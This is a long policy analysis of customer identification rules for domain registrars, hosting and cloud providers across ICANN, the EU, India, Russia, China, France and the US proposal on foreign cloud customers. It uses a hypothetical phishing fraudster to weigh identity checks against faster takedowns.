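The experiment, the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS), opened on 28 November 2023. A requester fills in a standard form, and ICANN forwards it to the registrar, which decides whether to disclose the data. Registrars join voluntarily. ICANN (2026) reports that 56 registrars with 51% of generic domains took part at the start. Participation peaked at 95 registrars and 60% of domains in February 2025, then fell to 80 registrars and 46% by the end of the two-year pilot.

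During those two years, people looked up more than 40,400 domains and made just over 3,700 requests. Aaron had estimated ordinary WHOIS queries at more than two billion a day. Most of those queries came from software and needed no personal details, so the two figures don't measure the same demand. But they show why a form that someone fills in for one domain at a time cannot replace the bulk searches investigators used to run.

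ICANN says registrars approved 26% of requests and denied 55%. Domain Brief gives 29% and 61%. The figures seem to differ because Domain Brief counts only the 3,337 requests that registrars had closed. By either count, registrars denied about twice as many requests as they approved.

Registrars had closed 3,038 requests by June 2025, according to ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025). They had approved 837, denied 1,865 and partly approved 33, and in 303 cases the data was already public. Registrars apparently gave more than one reason for some denials, since the reasons outnumber the denials. They cited data protection or other law 651 times, and an incomplete request or an unanswered question 639 times, so many refusals had little to do with privacy. Tucows found that about a fifth of the requests it was receiving came from people who had used the wrong service, often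 its own customers who wanted help with their accounts. The RDRS had no way to redirect them, so Tucows had to mark their requests as denied.

Approved requests took 7.67 days on average and denied requests 16.4 days. The monthly averages varied widely because the numbers were small. Murphy (2024), in *It now takes TWO WEEKS to get a Whois record with RDRS*, reported an average of 14.09 days for approvals in April 2024. The average was down to 3.3 days by March 2025, according to the trade news site Domain Incite, and was 28.94 days in June 2025, when there were only 17 approvals. Requesters could mark a request as urgent, but registrars moved 140 requests from the fast queue to the ordinary one and none the other way.

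These delays may be tolerable in a trademark dispute but are far too long for a phishing page, and that difference probably explains who used the service. Owners of trademarks and other intellectual property made 32% of the requests, police 15%, and security researchers and incident response teams together about 5%. The low number of security requests is poor evidence that investigators no longer need the data, because more than a third of respondents to the 2021 survey already considered such requests too laborious or not worth their time.

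Tucows left the pilot in March 2025. It objected to the misdirected requests and to ICANN receiving personal and business data that ICANN should not have. The concern about data is reasonable for any central service, since its log shows which domains each country's police are investigating. On the other side of the debate, the ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on RDRS Policy Alignment Analysis* (2025) concluded that the service was marginally helpful for routing requests but had not proved a success. The standing committee still recommended keeping the service, mainly because nothing existed to replace it, and in October 2025 the board extended it for up to two years.

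### The rules since August 2025

A permanent Registration Data Policy replaced the interim rules on 21 August 2025. According to ICANN, it places new duties on registrars and registries when they process requests for hidden data. RDAP had already officially replaced WHOIS as the lookup service for generic domains on 28 January 2025, according to the data vendor WhoisFreaks. RDAP can show different details to different users, which WHOIS never could, so the technology for layered access now exists. There is still no agreement on who should see which details, or on who should check users' identities.

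Enforcement has been light so far. Between September 2025 and March 2026, ICANN received 77 complaints about requests for data and opened investigations into registrars over 26 of them, according to its *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026). It closed 47 as out of scope, some because the complainant had never sent the registrar a request and others because the domain was behind a proxy. Registrars' duty to consider disclosure covers only redacted details, and a record that shows a proxy's details has none.

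This gap is large. Interisle, the firm behind both of Aaron's studies, repeated its count in January 2024 and found that proxies covered 58.2% of generic domains, twice the share in late 2020, while redaction had fallen to 31%. Many registrars had moved their customers to proxies, often for free. The standing committee has suggested that registrars might have to consider requests for the names of customers who use the registrars' own proxies, but this would need a new policy.

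The police may get faster access first. In October 2026 ICANN was testing whether officers could sign in to the request service through systems run by the FBI and Interpol, so that registrars would know a request really came from the police. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems for Domain Registration Data* describes the test as preparation for a rule requiring registrars to answer urgent requests within 24 hours. Urgent requests are those involving an imminent threat to life, a risk of serious injury, a threat to critical infrastructure or the exploitation of children, according to *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (2026). A request about an ordinary phishing page would not qualify, nor would one from a private security company trying to take such a page down.

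Registrars can still choose to hide company records. In May 2026 the committee of governments that advises ICANN asked again for registrars to collect and publish the details of legal persons, which the GDPR does not protect. ICANN's board replied in August that the policy would not change, according to Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten*. ICANN will write guidance and add data fields for registrars that want to distinguish legal persons from individuals. Its board approved these measures in March 2022, but ICANN has not started work on them. Germany's .de registry has published company details since December 2025 because the NIS2 directive requires it.

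## What hosting providers had to know about their customers, 2000 to 2025

ICANN's contract required registrars to record a name for every domain, though some customers gave false ones. Hosting providers mostly had no such duty. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States focused on how providers responded to complaints about customers, and let them decide how much to find out about customers beforehand.

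### The European exemption from liability

A large host stores far more pages than its staff could read, so hosting would be very risky if courts held hosts responsible for all of them. The European Union's *Directive 2000/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), usually called the E-Commerce Directive, removed most of that risk. Under Article 14, a host is not liable for what a customer stores if it does not know about the illegal material or activity. To avoid damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. Article 15 forbids governments to make hosts monitor everything they store or look for illegal activity.

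These rules give a host good reason to read complaints but no reason to verify its customers' identities. A host that rented a server to someone using an obviously false name has the same protection as one that kept a copy of the customer's passport. The directive's preamble states that the directive cannot prevent people from using open networks such as the internet anonymously.

Member states could also require hosts to give the authorities, on request, information that identifies their storage customers. But disclosure achieves little if the host collected only an invented name. The directive also requires the operators of commercial websites, rather than their hosts, to show visitors their name, address and email address. Phishers get around this by copying the details of the company they are imitating.

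### Notice and action

The European Union's *Digital Services Act*, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept the exemption and the ban on general monitoring, and added a standard complaint procedure called notice and action. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2022) requires every host to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The host's reporting system should ask why the content is illegal and where exactly it is located, and for the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. People who report child sexual abuse can leave out their name.

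A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A host that then does nothing risks losing its exemption from liability. A notice about a fake parcel payment page should meet this test easily, because the host can compare the page with the real company's site, but a notice claiming that an article is defamatory often will not. The host has to confirm that it received the notice, decide what to do and tell the sender. If it removes something, it generally has to tell the customer why, which offers some protection against false complaints.

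The Act sets no deadline in hours, but hosts larger than a small firm must publish how many notices they receive each year and the median time they take to act. This gives researchers some data on how well the complaint duty works, which is more than most governments have published about their SIM registers.

Two provisions of the Act show how little a host needs to know about its customers. A host has to explain a removal to the customer only if it has the customer's electronic contact details, so the drafters evidently expected that some hosts would not have them. And when an authority orders a host to identify a customer, the order can cover only information the host has already collected to provide the service, which may be just an email address and a payment record.

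The European Union's Act does contain an identity mandate, but it applies to online marketplaces. Its third chapter, *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a marketplace to obtain a trader's name, contact details and payment account, along with a copy of an identity document or an electronic identification. Before letting the trader sell, the marketplace must make best efforts to check that the information is reliable, using free official databases or supporting documents. It must keep the information for six months after the contract ends and then delete it.

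A woman who sells candles through a marketplace therefore has to show her identity card, but if she rents a server and opens her own shop, her host doesn't have to ask for it. The difference makes sense for protecting consumers, since a marketplace brings buyers and sellers together and a host only supplies the machine. It makes less sense for preventing fraud, because a fraudster can rent a server too. By 2026 some European hosts were checking their customers' identities anyway.

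### The American position

American law also left hosts free not to identify their customers, and it gave them less reason to act on complaints. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects hosts from most civil claims over what their customers publish, even after someone has complained. The main exceptions are federal criminal law and intellectual property. For copyright, a 1998 law created a takedown procedure much like the later European one. It also lets copyright owners subpoena a host for an alleged infringer's identity, but the host only has to provide the information it has. Investigators can also subpoena a customer's name, address and payment details from the host's records, but the name may be false. In practice, American hosts remove phishing pages because the pages violate their terms of service and because other networks may block hosts that leave them up.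 In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers.

### India's directions of April 2022

India went much further. Its national cyber incident agency, CERT-In, complained that when it investigated an attack, service providers sometimes did not have the information it needed. On 28 April 2022 it issued CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), which require data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers (rented shares of a machine) to register their customers. The same duty covers virtual private network (VPN) services, which pass a user's traffic through their own servers and so hide the user's address from the sites they visit. For each customer, the provider must record:

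- a validated name
- the dates of the hire
- the internet (IP) addresses that the customer received or is using
- the email address, IP address and time at sign-up
- the purpose of hiring the service
- a validated address and contact numbers
- the customer's "ownership pattern".

The provider has to keep this record for at least five years after the customer leaves. By comparison, a European marketplace must delete a trader's details after six months.

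The IP addresses and dates are probably the most useful fields for tracing. A server's address passes from one customer to the next, so an investigator who has only the address can identify the wrong customer unless the host recorded who had it on the day of the attack. A record under a false name can still link one attack to others, as it could in the old public WHOIS. The "purpose" field seems much less useful, because a phisher can write "web shop".

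The directions are weakest on names, which they require to be "validated" without defining the word. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan pointed out that they give no details of how validation should work. An annex lists passports, driving licences and other acceptable documents, but it belongs to a separate duty on cryptocurrency exchanges to know their customers. A cloud company could plausibly read its duty as anything from having customers return a code to having them show a passport. The ownership requirement is also light. CERT-In (2022) explained in its answers to common questions that providers should record whether the customer is an individual, a partnership or a company, with brief details of its key managers. The American proposal would have made providers identify the people who own or control a company, which is much harder.

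It is also not entirely clear which hosts must do this. The Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, listed web-hosting companies among those covered by the directions as a whole. But the paragraph on customer registration does not mention ordinary web hosting, in which the host runs many customers' sites on one machine.

The directions were due to take effect in late June. On 27 June, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed the validation of customers' names, addresses and phone numbers until 25 September, and gave micro, small and medium-sized firms the same extension for all their duties. Providers had asked for more time to build a system for validating customers, so even those willing to comply apparently did not have one ready. A provider that breaks the directions faces a fine of up to 100,000 rupees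 (about US$1,300 at the time), up to a year in prison for those responsible, or both. CERT-In said it would use this power reasonably, when a breach was deliberate.

### The VPN servers leave

The rule was hardest on VPN companies, many of which promise not to record which customer used which IP address. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister responsible, said in May that companies unwilling to keep such records should "pull out of India" (The Record, *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law*, 2022).

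ExpressVPN (2022) announced on 2 June that it was removing its servers from India. Its customers could still get an Indian IP address through servers in Singapore and Britain, and the company expected them to notice very little difference. Surfshark and NordVPN announced similar withdrawals within weeks.

ExpressVPN overstated the rule when it told customers that companies would have to store their "usage patterns". The official list does not include these, and ExpressVPN may have misread "ownership pattern". But recording which customer had which IP address, and when, would still have broken its promise of anonymity.

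The VPN companies' withdrawal from India clearly displaced the service, but not necessarily any abuse. Anyone who wanted an anonymous Indian IP address could still get one. Indian police can no longer seize or inspect the physical servers, so India has to ask foreign companies for records that the companies say they don't keep. The VPN companies could leave easily because their customers barely care where the servers are. A cloud customer who needs fast connections to users in Mumbai would find it harder to move.

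The government eventually acted against some VPN companies. In early 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps, including Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, from their Indian stores at the request of the home ministry's cybercrime centre. Tom's Guide's *Top VPN becomes the latest to be hit* (2025) called this the first major enforcement of the VPN rules. That may be right, but the centre did not specify which law the apps had broken, according to Candid.Technology's *Indian Gov orders removal of 6+ VPN apps from app stores*. Removing an app affects even a company that has no servers in India.

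The digital rights group EFF (2022) called the directions mass surveillance and said the government had published them without consulting stakeholders. CERT-In says it held a stakeholder consultation in March 2022. Both accounts could be partly true if officials consulted selected companies but not the public. In response to privacy concerns, CERT-In said it would request information case by case after an incident, not collect it continuously. But the directions allow it to order information in "near real-time" for preventive purposes as well as after an attack, and they don't require a judge's approval. Germany's phone register didn't require a judge's approval either, but outside officials could at least inspect the searches.

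No published study seems to have measured whether attacks from Indian servers fell after 2022, or how often the new records led to a suspect.

### Russia, China and France

Russia and China make identification a condition of service. A 2023 Russian law requires hosts to join a state register and serve only customers whose identity has been verified, for example through their account on the government's online services portal. Unregistered hosts have been barred from operating in Russia since February 2024. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires customers to give their real identity for internet access, domain registration and several other services. A 2022 Chinese law against telecom and online fraud names server hosting, rented web space and cloud services, and requires providers to refuse customers who will not give their real identity.

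Since 2004, France's law on the digital economy has required hosts to keep data that could identify anyone who helped to create the content they store. A 2011 decree required them to keep names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and payment details for a year, but only if they normally collected them. A 2021 decree lengthened the period for basic identity details to five years after the contract ends. French law also lets private individuals run a website without publishing their name if they have given their identity to the host. This resembles what WHOIS proxy services offered, except that the law provides for it and nobody has to pay extra.

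| Country | What the host must do before serving a customer | How it confirms the identity |
|---|---|---|
| India | Record seven details, including a "validated" name | The directions do not say |
| Russia | Refuse anyone who has not passed identification | By a method the government has approved |
| China | Refuse anyone who does not give a real identity | The two laws demand real information and leave the method to other rules |
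| France | Nothing beyond its usual sign-up | No check required |

The French rule burdens honest customers the least and probably does the least to stop dishonest ones. It prevents hosts from deleting useful records too early, but it does nothing to correct false ones. The Russian rule is much closer to verification because it can rely on an identity that the state has already checked. It also gives the state more control, since officials decide which hosts may operate and how customers prove who they are. Russia and China both censor the web, and a record that identifies the owner of a phishing page will also identify the owner of a banned news site. None of these rules stops a phisher from renting a server in another country to attack people at home.

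### Hosts that ignore complaints

A duty to handle complaints depends on the host wanting to stay within the law, but bulletproof hosts sell protection from it. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published *Bulletproof Defense* in November 2025 with eight partner agencies from six countries, including the United States. The guidance defines bulletproof hosts as providers that knowingly market and lease infrastructure to cybercriminals. They do not cooperate in good faith with court orders or complaints from victims. Some demand so much paperwork from the person complaining that the complaint goes nowhere.

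Bulletproof hosts used to be easier to avoid, because a network could block all of a host's addresses. According to CISA, they increasingly resell servers leased or stolen from legitimate hosts, data centres and cloud companies, which may be unaware of it. Their addresses are then mixed with those of honest customers, so blocking the whole network cuts off the honest customers too. They can also move to a new network identity within days.

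The guidance therefore recommends that internet service providers "know their customers" before leasing infrastructure to them, though providers face no penalty for ignoring this advice. The agencies suggest collecting personal data, authenticated proof of identity, bank details and company information, such as the international identifier that companies use in financial transactions. Providers can test the bank details by having the customer pay one cent. All of this must comply with privacy law.

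The agencies also recommend reversing the contact test that ICANN's registrars use, so that the customer sends a code to the provider. They found that bulletproof hosts may use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. The reversed test is a clever and inexpensive improvement, but it is still a validation check, and a criminal who sets up an ordinary mailbox will pass it.

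The checks are aimed mainly at the bulletproof host, the company leasing the servers, rather than the phisher who rents one from it. This is easier than identifying every user of every server, because a provider has far fewer wholesale customers than there are people renting from them, and each wholesale contract is worth enough to pay for some human work. But a front company with real papers and a real bank account could pass every check, so the agencies also recommend action after the sale. Providers could agree on a code of conduct, write it into the contracts under which their networks connect, and block a host's malicious addresses for a set period, such as 90 days. They would then ask whether the host had removed the abusive customers, and block it again if it had not.

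The agencies aim only to make bulletproof hosting less useful and perhaps push criminals towards hosts that answer complaints. A phisher who moves from a host that ignores complaints to one that removes pages within hours is still committing fraud, but he will probably defraud fewer people.

### A phishing page on a rented server

Victor, the hypothetical parcel fraudster, shows how the two kinds of duty compare. He rents a server, puts up his fake payment page and sends his text messages at 6 p.m. on Friday. A bank reports the page to the host at 9 p.m. The host's staff look at the report the next morning and take the page down at 9 a.m. If the page earned Victor $100 an hour, he made $1,500 in the 15 hours it was online.

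The duty to act on complaints got this page taken down without anyone learning who Victor is. It works even when customers use invented names, stolen cards or willing straw registrants, because the host only needs to see that the page is fraudulent. Honest customers didn't have to show identity documents. But the page had already run for most of its useful life, and Victor can open another account under a new name that afternoon.

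If the host has to check an identity document and match it to the customer's face, Victor needs Jonas to open the account. Victor might pay him $50, several times what some people in Singapore accepted for a phone line. That is about 3% of what the page earned, so the identity check alone is unlikely to deter Victor. If the host also had someone on duty on Friday night and removed the page within an hour of the report, Victor would earn only $400, and Jonas's fee would take an eighth of it. The two measures work better together, since they raise the cost of each server and reduce what it earns, but in this example the faster response lowers Victor's profit far more than the identity check does.

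The identity duty has two other effects. The police can question Jonas, as they could if he had lent Victor a SIM. The host can also refuse Jonas the next time, so Victor has to keep finding new helpers. That could be a considerable obstacle if Victor needs hundreds of servers. It is a much smaller one if Jonas can open an account with another host, and hosts do not normally share lists of rejected customers.

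Now suppose that Victor rents from a reseller, which has leased the machine from a large host and divided it among 40 customers. The bank looks up the page's address and finds the large host, which forwards the complaint to the reseller. If the reseller is slow to act, the large host can shut down the machine, but that would cut off 39 other customers, so it will probably wait and the page will stay up.

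Resale weakens the identity duty more. The large host can still switch off a machine at any time, but the only customer it has thoroughly checked is the reseller. If the reseller asked Victor only for an email address, nobody has a record of Jonas, and an order to the large host cannot produce one. India's directions cover resellers that rent out virtual servers, but a reseller abroad has little reason to fear an Indian fine. The large host could require resellers by contract to identify their customers, but it would have to inspect their records to know whether they did.

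## The US proposal to identify cloud customers, 2021 to 2026

The US government proposed making American cloud providers responsible for how their foreign resellers identify customers. The proposal grew out of a narrower order, Executive Order 13984, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. Trump's national security adviser, Robert C. O'Brien, said the order closed a longstanding loophole (*Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, 2021). The Biden administration kept the order, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway, Faces Uncertain Future*, and added the duties on foreign resellers through a second order in October 2023. The Commerce Department published the full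 proposal on 29 January 2024.

### What a provider would have to do

Each provider would write its own customer identification program and apply it to every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner. The program had to collect at least:

- the customer's full legal name, or every name under which a business operates
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
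- for a company, the country whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- an email address and a phone number
- the IP addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The list doesn't include national identity numbers because the department decided, after public feedback, that verifying them would be too burdensome and wasn't necessary. Pakistan's phone shops could check such a number against one national register, but an American provider with customers in a hundred countries has no equivalent.

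The access log is probably the most useful item for tracing. SIM and domain registers record who bought a service, whereas this log would also provide some evidence of who was using it. If an account opened in Lisbon were suddenly administered from Minsk, the provider could ask why. An attacker can hide their location with a VPN, but would have to use it every time they connected.

A provider could verify identity with documents, other methods (such as comparing the details with a credit agency's records) or both. It must be able to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is. This goes further than ICANN's rule, which a returned code satisfies, but it gives providers a lot of discretion. The proposal doesn't require a face match, so a provider might accept a photograph of a stolen passport. The department asked commenters whether it should refer providers to the government's digital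 identity guidelines, which would have set a firmer standard.

The provider would have to verify customers before opening their accounts, but its program would also have to set out how a customer could use an account during verification, for example with restricted permissions. The department asked for comments on whether to allow this early access. The choice matters a great deal for deterrence, since an attacker who needs a server for only two days can use a provisional account. The program would also set out when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed, and how an honest customer could correct the problem.

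Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and only employees who needed the records could see them. Customers' names would mostly stay with the provider, although separate reports on large AI training runs would name the customer. The department would receive a yearly certification with the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers and the number of foreign accounts still unverified. Investigators who wanted a name would have to use existing legal process. Keeping names with each provider protects privacy better than a central database like Mexico's RENAUT, because no single leak could expose every customer.

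American resellers would count as providers and need their own programs. Foreign resellers would need them too, and the American provider would have to collect each foreign reseller's program, certify it every year and drop the reseller within 30 days if the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed a serious failing. Providers would have to "ensure" that resellers carry out their programs, but the proposal does not explicitly require them to inspect the resellers' customer records. A reseller whose staff carelessly applied a good written program might therefore go unnoticed until somebody traced an attack to it.

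The government could also bar named foreign persons, or customers in a whole country, from opening accounts. The department wrote in its explanation that such a ban would take effect 30 days after publication, but the proposed rule gives providers at least 180 days before they must act. Either delay would give a hacking group time to move its servers.

### Why Americans would need checking too

To find out which customers are foreign, a provider would have to check whether every customer and every beneficial owner is a "US person". The proposal defines this as a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under American law or anyone located in the United States. Because Victor, the parcel fraudster, could falsely claim to live in Ohio, the proposal requires "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person.

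In its explanation, the department says that providers would not have to verify Americans' identities. That seems to conflict with the due diligence duty. In practice, the rule would treat American and foreign customers differently mainly after the check. Once a provider had confirmed that a customer and all its owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would no longer apply, including the requirements to log access and keep records for two years.

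This exemption spares Americans some loss of privacy, but it also gives Victor a way to get an account without being identified. If he pays someone in Ohio to open it, the provider will see that the customer is American and treat the account as exempt. The exemption covers only accounts for that person's own use, but the provider has no easy way of knowing who will use the account. A phone operator would at least have the straw registrant's name in its register, while the cloud provider might not have to keep a name at all.

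A Delaware company is a US person, but the provider would still have to find out who owns or controls it. The 25% ownership test would miss five foreign partners with 20% each, unless one of them exercised "substantial control". The department was still asking commenters how to define that phrase.

### How far the definition reaches

The definition of IaaS excludes domain registration, but the U.S. Department of Commerce says it includes three services that people often buy along with a domain. Domain name resolution turns a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. A content delivery network keeps copies of a website on servers close to its visitors. Proxy services here relay internet traffic and are unrelated to the proxies that hid registrants' names in WHOIS.

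Many registrars also host websites and run domain name resolution for their customers. They had already been through the arguments over WHOIS, and had spent 2018 working out how little customer data they could show. Cloudflare, for example, sells domains as well as resolution, content delivery and proxying. If a French customer bought a domain from such a company and pointed it at a website, the company would need the customer to reply to an email and would normally hide the customer's name from the public. To provide the resolution service, the US proposal would also require the company to verify the customer's identity, so it would have to collect more data.

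The department wanted a broad definition because attackers use many kinds of service. But its reading seems broader than its own text, which describes IaaS as a product on which customers can run software of their choice, while a customer of a resolution service normally just enters addresses in a table. The duties apply only to customers with an "account", so they presumably wouldn't cover someone who uses a public resolution service without signing up.

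### An exemption for providers that watch for abuse

A provider could get an exemption from the identification program by persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it had a good "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The provider would have to list the warning signs relevant to its services, such as suspicious identity papers, unusual activity or a complaint from a victim, and keep the list up to date. It would also have to look for those signs and respond to them, for instance by suspending the account. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. The Secretary would consult the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence before deciding, and could revoke the exemption at any time.

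The department was in effect accepting that monitoring what accounts do can replace identifying their owners. The evidence supports this for deterrence. Without asking for identity documents, eNom stopped two-thirds of the pharmacy domains that researchers had found there, although the sellers kept operating elsewhere. The exemption looks worse for tracing, since an exempt provider might hold only an email address and somebody else's card number. It hardly works for exclusion, because a customer from a barred country may never misuse the account.

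Although an exempt provider would collect fewer documents, it would also intrude on its customers' privacy by watching them more closely. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators forensic information, so providers would be rewarded for not waiting for a court order. Some commenters had opposed any exemption, arguing that it defeated the purpose of the 2021 order.

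Providers without an exemption would have up to a year after a final rule to comply. Indian providers got about five months for the same kind of task, including an extension they had asked for.

### The proposal beside the earlier rules

| | US cloud proposal | SIM cards (Pakistan) | Domains (ICANN's contract) | Hosting (India's directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Provider or reseller | Phone shop, through the national identity authority | Registrar | Hosting or cloud provider |
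| What proof | Documents, other methods or both | Identity card number and matching fingerprint | A returned email or phone code | A "validated" name and address, by an undefined method |
| How often | Before the account opens, then periodically | At purchase; once for older lines, by May 2015 | Within 15 days of purchase, transfer or change of holder, and again if details look wrong | At sign-up |
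| Who may see the data | Employees who need it; investigators with legal process | The operator, and police who ask about a number | Anyone until May 2018; since then, people whose requests the registrar grants | CERT-In, by order and without a judge |
| What happens on failure | Provider refuses, restricts or closes the account | The line does not work | Registrar checks by hand or suspends the domain | Provider risks a fine, and its managers risk prison |

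As written, the American proposal would require more than the domain and hosting rules but less than Pakistan's. It differs most from Pakistan's in how much discretion it gives each company. Every Pakistani shop had to run the same match against the same register, whereas each American provider would design its own check. Some displacement could therefore happen among American providers, as attackers and other customers who fail a strict provider's check try a laxer one. The department could inspect providers' programs and order improvements, but it had not decided whether to approve them in advance.

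### What it would cost

The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies sell cloud services. The low estimate starts with 25 core providers and assumes that 20 of them would need a new program. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecom resellers, though the department thought most probably didn't resell cloud services.

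The calculation below gives a rough cost per provider and per customer. It divides the department's totals by the number of companies running a program and, separately, by the number of accounts they would check. The totals use a 7% discount rate and spread one-off costs over ten years.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies running a program | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts checked per company per year | 100 | 1,000 |
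| Total cost per year | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |
| Cost per company per year | about $13,800 | about $93,500 |
| Cost per new account, including paperwork | about $138 | about $93 |
| Cost of the check alone | $39 | $39 |

The $39 covers 20 minutes of an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads. In both estimates, most of the money goes on paperwork related to the checks. Updating the program would cost more than checking customers, because managers and lawyers would have to review it at least once a year.

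The low total is almost certainly an underestimate. It implies that the whole American cloud industry, which the department describes as dominated by four large providers, would check only 2,000 new accounts a year. If those 20 companies instead checked a total of one million new accounts, an illustrative figure, the checks alone would cost $39 million. Software would probably bring the price per check well below $39. Pakistan's fingerprint campaign cost phone companies about 60 cents a line, partly because wages were lower and checks against the register were automated.

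The department's estimate leaves out several costs. It covers the work of checking new accounts but not existing ones, and it makes no separate allowance for confirming that American customers are American. It excludes foreign resellers' costs because foreign companies would bear them. The department also did not estimate lost sales or the value of customers' time.

The rule would be much harder on small hosts than the averages show. Under the department's lowest assumptions, a company without foreign resellers would spend about $8,100 a year learning the rule and writing, updating and certifying its program, however few customers it had. Spread over 10,000 new foreign customers a year, that adds less than a dollar to the $39 check, but with only 50 the total rises to about $200 each. If those 50 customers paid $10 a month, the host would need 20 months of their payments to cover the cost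 of identifying them. The sensible response would be to refuse foreign customers, although the host would still have to find out who was foreign. Honest customers abroad would then lose access even if their papers were in order.

The department did not put a value on the benefits. It said it could not calculate with certainty how many attacks targeted the IaaS industry, but that the losses were undoubtedly high. That may well be right, but the rule's cost should be compared only with the losses it would prevent, and the department had no estimate of those.

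### Objections, and the department's replies

In its 2024 proposal, the department summarised and answered the 21 comments it had received on a September 2021 notice. Commenters generally supported verifying customers' identities, but their objections raised much the same problems that had come up with phones and domains.

Some commenters worried that collecting customers' details would break the GDPR or California's privacy law. The department replied that its requirements were consistent with the law, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exemption applied. Many other commenters wanted the rule to restore American police's access to domain registration data that had become harder to get since the GDPR. The rule did not do so because the department left registrars out.

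This reply is somewhat hasty, because the list includes home addresses and access logs. The GDPR accepts a legal duty as grounds for processing personal data only if the duty comes from EU or member state law, so providers following a US rule would need another basis for checking a German customer. They would probably rely on legitimate interest, as people who request redacted WHOIS records do. They would still have a better case than registrars had before 2018, because they would keep the records private instead of publishing them.

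Other commenters argued that foreign customers would move to foreign providers because the US government might cut off their whole country. The department answered that it would weigh the competitive damage to American companies before imposing a ban. It also left foreign subsidiaries of American providers outside the rule, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's services would probably count as a foreign reseller.

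The earlier cases suggest that the customers who can move most easily will leave first. Spammers abandoned .cn within days, and VPN companies left India within weeks. A hacker who replaces servers all the time can move faster than a bank that has built its systems on an American cloud. If he moves to a host in another country, American networks may be slightly better off, since attacks from domestic servers can be harder to spot. But American investigators can no longer simply serve legal process on the provider, so the rule could make tracing harder in the cases it was written for.

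Some commenters thought the rule would be ineffective because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. The silicone fingerprints used in Pakistan and the paid SIM suppliers in Singapore support this view. The department did not answer this point directly. Its main complaint was that attackers replace servers too quickly for the government to track them or find their victims, and even a partly false record could help with that. If an attacker pays for six servers with the same stolen card, the card number links the servers, just as a reused false name once linked domains in WHOIS. This is a reasonable argument for keeping payment details and access logs, but a much weaker one for checking passports.

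The department accepted that some companies would pay more to comply, but noted that providers could fit their programs to their size and risks, and that an American reseller could adopt its supplier's program instead of writing one. It refused to exempt small companies as a group, because attackers could use even a small provider to reach critical infrastructure. Another reason not to exempt them is that attackers would know which providers to move to.

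### A proposal without a final rule

As of late 2026, the rule appears to be neither final nor formally withdrawn. Comments on the 2024 text closed on 29 April 2024, and a policy tracker's entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no later step. The rule was still on the department's agenda in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the 2023 order, which had provided much of the stated basis for the duties on foreign resellers, but he did not revoke the 2021 order, which he had signed.

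The Department of Commerce has since prioritised other work. Its *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), published in August, covers regulatory work up to the end of October 2026. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for that agenda lists three main actions for the bureau in charge of the cloud proposal, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud proposal isn't one of them, and the statement announces neither a final rule nor a withdrawal. In November 2026 the same bureau addressed cloud customers through an export rule, under which some chip licences depend on who rents the computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

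## Europe's return to verified domain registration, 2022 to 2026

While the American cloud proposal stalled, the European Union adopted binding identity rules for domain names. Its NIS2 directive of December 2022 is mainly about cybersecurity in sectors such as energy and finance, but Article 28 covers domain registration. A directive takes effect through national laws, which governments had until October 2024 to pass.

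### What Article 28 requires

The six paragraphs of the NIS2 Directive's *Article 28, Database of domain name registration data* give registries and registrars the following duties:

1. Collect accurate and complete registration data and keep it in a dedicated database, in line with data protection law.
2. Record the domain name, the registration date, the registrant's name, email address and phone number, and the email and phone number of whoever administers the domain, if that is someone else.
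3. Have procedures, including verification procedures, to keep the data accurate and complete, and publish those procedures.
4. Publish the data that is not personal without undue delay after registration.
5. Give specific data to "legitimate access seekers" who make a lawful and properly justified request, and reply to every request within 72 hours.
6. Cooperate so that these duties do not lead to duplicate collection of data.

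This reverses some of the changes that followed the GDPR without changing the GDPR itself. Registrars covered by NIS2 can no longer choose to hide company details, as ICANN's 2018 rules allowed. Private individuals' details stay out of public view, and anyone who wants them still has to ask. The reply must come within 72 hours, but it can be a refusal. That is still much faster than ICANN's request service, where approvals took more than a week on average.

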